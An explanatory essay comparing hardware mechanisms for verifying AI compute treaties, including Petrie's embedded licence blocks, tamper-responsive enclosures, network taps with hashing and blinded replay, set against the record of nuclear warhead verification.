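Firmware looks like a good thing to withhold because a chip can't start without it. Petrie and Aarne discuss an enclosure that derives a secret key from its physical properties, such as the electrical behaviour of a mesh in its walls. Cutting the enclosure would change those properties and destroy the key. The accelerator could then no longer decrypt its firmware or the finely tuned settings it needs to run.

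But every accelerator of the same type can use the same firmware, so an attacker who obtains one decrypted copy can unlock all of them. Petrie and Aarne note that a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak a copy. If the prover's own industry made the compute die, no leak is needed, because the maker wrote the firmware. The maker could also hide a working copy in the die's permanent memory.

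Session keys don't have this weakness, because a stolen one exposes only one sender's traffic for one session and doesn't unlock other packages.

### Petrie's embedded off-switch

The most detailed design for withholding puts the locks inside the compute die itself. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks among the circuits that do the arithmetic. Each block performs a simple but necessary task, such as sending a packet of data left or right depending on the first digit of its address. Each block works as follows:

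1. When the chip powers on, the block sets its usage allowance to zero and generates a random 128-bit nonce.
2. The chip sends the nonces from all its blocks to the body that grants licences.
3. That body signs a licence for each nonce and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key that the factory built into its circuitry, and increases its allowance by a fixed amount.
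5. Each operation the block performs reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops performing its task.

The blocks are off by default, so nobody has to send a stop signal, which could not reliably reach a chip in an unknown, shielded building. They also store no secrets, because the public key they hold can't be used to forge licences.

Petrie estimates that each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100. Renewing a licence means sending out the nonces, which Petrie puts at about 10 kilobytes per chip, but 10,000 blocks would need 160 kilobytes because each nonce takes 16 bytes. Owners of isolated data centres may object to sending out even this much, because stolen data can be disguised as random numbers.

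Someone who steals a finished chip would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. The usual tool for editing a chip is a focused ion beam, but Petrie notes that most are too coarse for the smallest features of current AI chips. Disturbing the power supply at the right moment might defeat one block, but the attacker would have to defeat thousands. Petrie concludes that chip locking reverses the defender's usual disadvantage of having to stop every attempt.

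That reasoning doesn't apply to the maker of the compute die. The maker can include one hidden route around the blocks in the blueprint, and the factory will copy it into every chip. Petrie proposes auditing the layout, confirming that all data and computing paths pass through several blocks, and taking apart a sample of finished chips. But the security die was supposed to make such an audit of the compute die unnecessary. The blocks would be easy to check, since they are small and repetitive, but inspectors would also have to trace the billions of transistors around them.

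A sabotaged random-number generator, like the one Becker and colleagues designed, could also defeat the scheme. If a block repeats an old nonce, the old licence works again. Petrie suggests that some blocks use a counter in permanent memory instead, which would need about 2,000 bits for daily licences over five years. Other blocks could use different cryptography, or none. This variety protects against unknown flaws but gives inspectors more designs to check.

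The embedded off-switch therefore gives firmer control than a security die if the verifier trusts the compute die's maker, but very little control if it doesn't. The main threat Petrie considers is a secret billion-dollar project run by a non-state group. Petrie includes a state that helps design and make the chips only in a more ambitious version of the threat model. Petrie also mentions placing blocks in the logic layer of an HBM stack, where they would be hard to reach. Under a treaty, this would also put them in a part the parties could audit. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described enforcement built into hardware as largely theoretical.

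### A state that cheats and a state that leaves

Verification can't physically prevent a violation, as Aarne and Petrie point out, so it relies on a covert adversary's fear of exposure. A tamper-evident lock may be enough to deter a state that fears exposure, provided inspectors can visit.

Licences can help even in this case. A state might report some chips as lost and move them to a secret data centre, which Aarne and Petrie call the missing chips problem. If the chips need licences and the verifier stops renewing them, the chips lose most of their value to the cheater. An honest state that has lost chips can ask the verifier to stop renewing their licences too, to restore confidence.

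A state that leaves the treaty openly has no reason to hide what it is doing. It can expel the inspectors, keep the chips and put thousands of experts to work on the locks. Evidence of tampering is then useless, and the enclosure has to disable the accelerator instead. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to do this:

- Capacitors inside the enclosure could send a destructive voltage into the chip.
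- The chip could contain one-time electrical links called antifuses, and the enclosure could set enough of them to make the chip unusable.
- A small charge of nanothermite, a material that burns extremely hot, could destroy critical parts.

The antifuses would have to be part of the compute die, so a dishonest maker could build a chip that works regardless of how they are set. The capacitors and the nanothermite don't depend on the die's design in this way. Their sensors would need a battery, because otherwise the state could cut the power before opening the enclosure.

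Escaping a licence scheme takes much more work than stealing a model. One compromised device may be enough to extract a model's weights, but a state that wants to train without licences has to bypass the controls on thousands of accelerators. Suppose a specialist team needs a day to open one package without destroying it. A hundred teams would need 100 days to get through 10,000 chips, giving the other states time to respond. A flaw in the security die's code would be a much greater risk, because the state could exploit it across its whole fleet at once. The state could also look for one years before leaving the scheme, since the design is public.

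Claim 7 therefore fails if it depends on the die obeying an order. If audited silicon controls every outside link and the licences are short, a weaker form of the claim holds against a covert adversary, in which an unlicensed chip can't take part in work that needs other chips or outside data. The same equipment only delays a state that openly leaves the agreement. Nobody appears to know for how long, because the cost of defeating an enclosure many thousands of times is hard to estimate.

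### The owner's objection

An owner has good reason to fear a component that can stop its chips. In a crisis, a rival could shut down a country's AI data centres by refusing to renew licences. Petrie and Aarne also warn that a state could plant a flaw in the security hardware and trigger it later with a signal or a timer. The flaw might cause small, unpredictable errors instead of a visible shutdown, much as the Stuxnet malware secretly damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Capacitors that can destroy a chip increase the danger because the owner can't reverse the damage.

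*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, covers only technical feasibility, not disputes over sovereignty. Aarne and Petrie discuss those disputes and reject the idea that each bloc could build the guarantee processors for the other's chips, because a hidden flaw in the licence mechanism could let one bloc restrict the other. An open design that both sides have audited makes such a flaw less likely, but it doesn't settle who may refuse a licence.

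Their main reply is to share that power among several major states. If any one state's signature makes a licence valid, all of them have to refuse before anyone's chips stop. If a licence needs k signatures from n states, it takes n − k + 1 refusals to block it. With five states and three required signatures, for example, any three states can stop the chips of the other two.

This protection weakens the treaty. If one signature is enough, each of the five states can license its own chips forever, and claim 7 no longer restrains the countries most likely to train the largest models. If two are required, a state that breaks the rules needs only one ally to do the same. Requiring more signatures makes the limit more effective but also makes sabotage easier.

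Rules and software updates raise a similar problem. Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring every major party to approve new rules but letting a smaller group extend the old ones if talks fail. Otherwise one state could cause everyone's chips to lock by refusing to sign. But if one signature is enough to extend the rules, a state could publicly accept stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres.

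The parties could also guarantee a minimum amount of computing that nobody can revoke, such as the use of small clusters or of models the parties have already approved as safe. An owner would then know that hospitals and offices could keep using those models during a dispute. Petrie and Aarne see a serious drawback, since the parties couldn't repair a security flaw in this permanent guarantee without the owners' cooperation. The parties would also have to agree how much computing to guarantee, because a larger minimum would reassure owners more but leave a defecting state with more useful capacity.

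## Is it better to trust no chip in the package?

All the designs so far need at least one chip that both states trust. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft, Cankaya advises researchers to give such chips very low priority. In Cankaya's proposed system, each state would trust only chips from its own suppliers but could check what the other's devices do. The two states would jointly inspect only simple parts that contain no digital logic. The system would work with existing accelerators, so nobody would have to redesign a package.

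Cankaya also wants more detailed evidence than a count of operations. A treaty might let a state run an approved model but forbid using it for fraud or covert influence campaigns. The count would be the same whether or not the state complied, so the verifier would need evidence about individual uses of the model.

### Hashing the traffic at the boundary

Network taps, which copy the data passing through a cable, are already common. The stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse, for example, uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp traffic on its Frankfurt network. In Cankaya's system, the verifier's taps cover the links between a group of accelerators and everything outside the group. For a model that serves users, the group could be as small as a few hundred accelerators.

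1. A user's question enters through the tap and the answer leaves through it, mixed with other traffic.
2. The tap hashes the data in small batches, without interpreting it.
3. It sends only the hashes to the verifier, through an optical fibre. A splitter in the fibre gives the prover a copy of the same light.
4. The prover, who has the original data, recalculates the hashes and confirms that the tap sent nothing else.
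5. The prover stores the data, with a list of which hashes belong to which job.

The verifier now has a commitment to everything that crossed the boundary. It can later pick hashes at random and require the prover to produce the matching data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) notes that chat services often wrap each token in about 200 bytes of packaging. At that size, a site producing a million tokens per second would have to store about 17 terabytes a day, which its operator could easily afford.

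The splitter is one of the parts that both sides inspect. The simplest type is made of glass fibres fused together, so that light entering one fibre leaves through two. Inspectors can examine it under a microscope or take a random sample to a laboratory, and it has no circuitry that could hide a function.

The prover may still worry that the verifier's tap hides information in the brightness or timing of its light. To prevent this, the prover's equipment converts the signal from light to electricity and back, then sends it on in batches or at random times. A second splitter returns a copy to the tap, which can confirm that the prover hasn't changed the hashes.

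The verifier has the opposite worry, that the prover hides data in outgoing traffic. Network messages contain fields with arbitrary values, such as the random number that starts a connection. Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway that overwrites these fields with random numbers from a coin-flip protocol. In the usual form of this protocol, each side commits to a number, both reveal their numbers, and a formula combines them. The result is unpredictable even if one side's random-number generator is sabotaged, as long as the other side chose its number at random.

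They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. That is far less than the $30 million IFP proposes for a prototype guarantee processor, but the gateway is only one part of a system that also needs guarded buildings and a place to examine the data. Nobody has yet built a gateway of this kind in fixed circuitry.

A system without jointly trusted chips still needs trusted chips. Even the part that turns light into bits contains a complex signal processor. Cankaya acknowledges that securing the supply of such processors for one country's use takes years and expensive infrastructure. This fits poorly with the draft's aim of deploying the system within weeks or months, unless each state already has suitable parts.

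### Rerunning a job without showing the answer

The data behind the hashes includes users' messages and trade secrets, so the prover can't simply hand it over. Cankaya proposes putting at least three small computing clusters inside the prover's data centre, connected to the outside only by a few monitored links. The prover trusts one, the verifier another and a third party the last. All three receive the same data, rerun the job and check whether it was allowed. A result leaves only if they agree, and by default it reveals little more than which hashes the verifier asked about. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes an earlier proposal by Shavit that relies on a single neutral cluster that both sides trust.

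Rerunning a large model requires a fast accelerator, and a state may not have one that it trusts. Cankaya's solution is blinded replay, which pairs a small trusted device with an untrusted accelerator:

1. The small device checks the declared inputs and output against the hashes.
2. It sends the accelerator the model and the inputs, but not the declared output.
3. The accelerator does the calculation and returns its result.
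4. The small device compares the result with the declared output.

Suppose the prover invented the declared output, a list of 4,000 numbers, and secretly controls the accelerator. The accelerator has no practical way to return a matching list unless it has a copy of the invented one.

Blinding doesn't help if the prover's chips and the replay accelerator contain the same hidden function, because both could return the same wrong answer to certain inputs. Rerunning the job on a different kind of hardware could expose this. Emulating the prover's chip is another option, but one expert Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that it would take around 10,000 times the resources of the original computation, so it would suit only very small samples.

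Rounding is a problem here too, but Cankaya argues that a replay can match the original exactly if the prover records the chip model, the software versions, how it divided the job among chips, and how many requests it processed together. Only the last of these changes while the model is running. Cankaya has demonstrated exact replay with an unoptimised emulator and a model of 4 billion weights, far smaller than the models a treaty would cover.

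### The arms-control record

Cankaya's main argument against jointly trusted chips is that nuclear arms control has struggled to produce them. Treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, mainly verified the dismantling of missiles and bombers. One reason, according to *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, was that verifying that warheads were dismantled could have leaked their designs.

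Inspectors could check a warhead by comparing its radiation with that of a warhead they know is genuine. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) credits this method, template verification, to the US national laboratories. The radiation measurements contain design secrets, so developers put an information barrier between the detector and the inspector. The barrier consists of electronics and software that analyse the measurements and show only a result such as pass or fail. A guarantee processor would work in much the same way.

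The barrier also raises the same two fears. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) explains that a hidden function in the barrier could leak secrets to the inspectors or approve a fake warhead. The problem of verifying the warhead therefore becomes one of verifying the barrier's electronics.

Engineers built working barriers. Cankaya mentions CIVET, which ran jointly developed software on simple hardware, and TRIS, which used custom circuitry for a single operation. But Kütt and Glaser (2019) concluded in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that almost thirty years of research had produced no viable and widely accepted system. Developers found it hard to show that their prototypes had no hidden switches or side channels.

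Kütt and Glaser built their own prototype around the 6502, a processor from the 1970s with about 4,200 transistors. Its features are 8 micrometres across, more than 100 times the size of those on a 65-nanometre chip, so it is much easier to examine. It is also old enough that its designers never imagined anyone would use it for sensitive measurements, so they had little reason to plant a backdoor for that purpose. More recently, *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* described a system that uses about 500 analogue parts, such as resistors and transistors, in place of digital electronics. No treaty appears to have used either system.

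This record is a serious warning for anyone planning a security die. Everyone would know a new die's purpose from the start, so it would lack the advantage of age. It would also be far more complex than a 6502. Petrie estimates that one small licensing block would take almost 40,000 transistors, and a die that encrypted both NVLink and PCIe would also need about 130 encryption circuits.

The comparison is less damaging for a die that only sends heartbeats and answers location checks. Such a die handles no secret data about models, so a hidden function would have much less to leak. Aarne and Petrie also propose that each bloc supply its own processor and that the device lock if the outputs disagree. This applies Cankaya's principle inside the accelerator's enclosure and would make a backdoor in one processor less dangerous, although either side could lock the device by making its processor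 disagree on purpose.

### How soon could each method be ready?

Baker and colleagues divide verification into six layers:

1. security features built into the AI chips;
2. network taps;
3. analogue sensors, such as power meters;
4. programmes for whistleblowers;
5. interviews with staff;
6. national intelligence.

They think each layer could eventually verify compliance by itself. In their view, the first layer offers the clearest picture of what a chip is doing but has the worst security problems, because the chip reports on its own work.

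A security die is hard to place in this list. Baker and colleagues group flexHEG with the network taps because both use separate devices that the parties have examined. But a security die that signs the compute die's reports has the same weakness as the first layer.

They give no lead times in years, but expect the methods that rely on people to be available first. They also expect prover states to be able to get around the technical layers until research has advanced substantially. Hundreds of people work on a leading model, and any of them might report a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff. That advantage could shrink if AI systems take over more of the work.

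Scher and Thiergart, who worked at the same institute as Cankaya, gave rough estimates in November 2024:

| Method | Estimated time until ready |
|---|---|
| Chip registry and physical inspections | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of what enters and leaves data centres | Under 2 years |
| Location checks based on reply times | 2 to 4 years |
| Secure processor added beside existing AI chips | 1 to 2 years to develop, about 1 more to produce and fit |
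| Similar functions built into new AI chips | Perhaps 3 to 5 years |

The fourth row describes a processor that shares a tamper-proof box with a finished accelerator. A security die inside the package would probably take longer, because the maker would have to change the package. Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful than Cankaya about such processors. They expected a simple one to be much easier to secure than an entire AI chip, though they worried about hidden backdoors.

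### What the taps require

The taps are useful only if data cannot bypass them. Cankaya therefore assumes continuous monitoring of the building, the cables and everyone who enters, along with sensors for suspicious radio and sound signals. The draft's target is for the system to cost less than 10% as much as the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. For 10,000 accelerators at $30,000 each, 1% would be $3 million. Nobody appears to have shown that this would pay for the taps, the replay clusters and the guards.

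Cankaya considers it much more realistic to keep side channels below a few kilobits per second, by filtering power lines and jamming radio signals, than to block every one. At one kilobit per second, sending out the 810 gigabytes of a 405-billion-weight model would take about 200 years. But the same channel could carry about 30 tokens of text per second, or 2.7 million a day. The taps could therefore stop a prover from exporting a secretly trained model, but might not stop it from using one to answer a small number of valuable questions. Getting the questions in would be even easier, because Cankaya and colleagues place no limit on what a prover can hide in users' prompts.

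The replay clusters need even stricter protection, because the verifier's hardware handles the prover's secrets there. A device could leak one bit each time it deliberately disagreed with the others. Cankaya suggests agreeing on a maximum number of disagreements. With a limit of ten a year, leaking a 128-bit encryption key would take almost 13 years.

Training a model is harder to monitor than using it to answer questions. The group of accelerators inside the taps may have to be the whole training cluster, because the traffic between the cluster's parts is too heavy to tap easily. The taps would then record the training data going in and the finished model coming out, but none of the traffic within the cluster.

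### Comparing the two on the seven claims

The table assumes that the taps guard a whole site, and that an interlock covers all the package's outside links.

| Claim | Taps and replay at a guarded site | Security die in the package | Better support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Chip is present | Inspectors count the chips | Signed heartbeats | Security die |
| 2. Chip is in a stated area | Exact, but only inside the site | Works remotely, but the area may be hundreds of kilometres wide | Depends on the precision needed |
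| 3. Computation was correct | Reruns sampled jobs in full | Checks sampled matrix products | Replay for finished models, unclear for training |
| 4. Only declared partners | Covers the site's outside links | Covers each package separately | Taps now, interlock later |
| 5. Training stayed under a limit | Capacity bound for the site | Capacity bound for each model | Security die |
| 6. Nothing undeclared ran | Limits the results that can leave | Limits spare memory | Neither |
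| 7. Chip stops without a licence | Records traffic only | Interlock withholds keys | Security die |

Claim 3 shows the advantage of working outside the package. The compute die can't keep traffic out of the taps' record, and a replay covers the whole job, including steps that Freivalds' method can't check. An arithmetic check inside the package takes much less computation than a replay, but it relies on the compute die's description of the job. Neither method proves which chip did the work.

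For claim 4, taps could work on today's racks, whereas an interlock needs a redesigned package to cover NVLink. But the taps treat the whole site as one unit, so they couldn't stop a prover from joining several small permitted clusters in the same building. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing the chips into pods of, say, 128, with fast links inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. This would slow joint training but leave text services running, much as a traffic cap at an interlock would. Inspectors and cameras could check the wiring without access to the prover's code.

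The security die has the advantage wherever the verifier has no inspectors, because taps lose their value as soon as a state expels the people guarding them.

### Using both

Combining the security die with the taps would give the verifier two records that fail in different ways. Suppose the compute die falsely reports to the security die that it is answering users' questions while it trains an undeclared model. The reported answers should also appear in the taps' record of outgoing traffic. The prover would have to generate that traffic somewhere, and sending it in from another site would leave a trace unless the prover hid the answers in prompts. If each system had an independent 50% chance of exposing a violation, the two together would have a 75% chance.

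This calculation applies only to violations that both systems can detect. Neither detects a secret data centre full of unregistered chips, and Cankaya and colleagues exclude that problem from their design. Scher and Thiergart, like Baker and colleagues, recommend tracking chips from the factory, and point out that fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced ones. Finding the millions of chips already sold would depend on reports from owners, intelligence services and informants.

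The two systems also don't have to start together. A treaty signed in the next year or two would have to begin with inspections, a chip registry and perhaps taps, because no security die is ready. Makers could add audited dies as they replaced older accelerators. By then, the parties would know how often the taps raised false alarms and whether states were willing to keep foreign monitoring equipment in their data centres. If states weren't willing, the parties would need the security die much more, even though it would be hard to make one that both sides trust.
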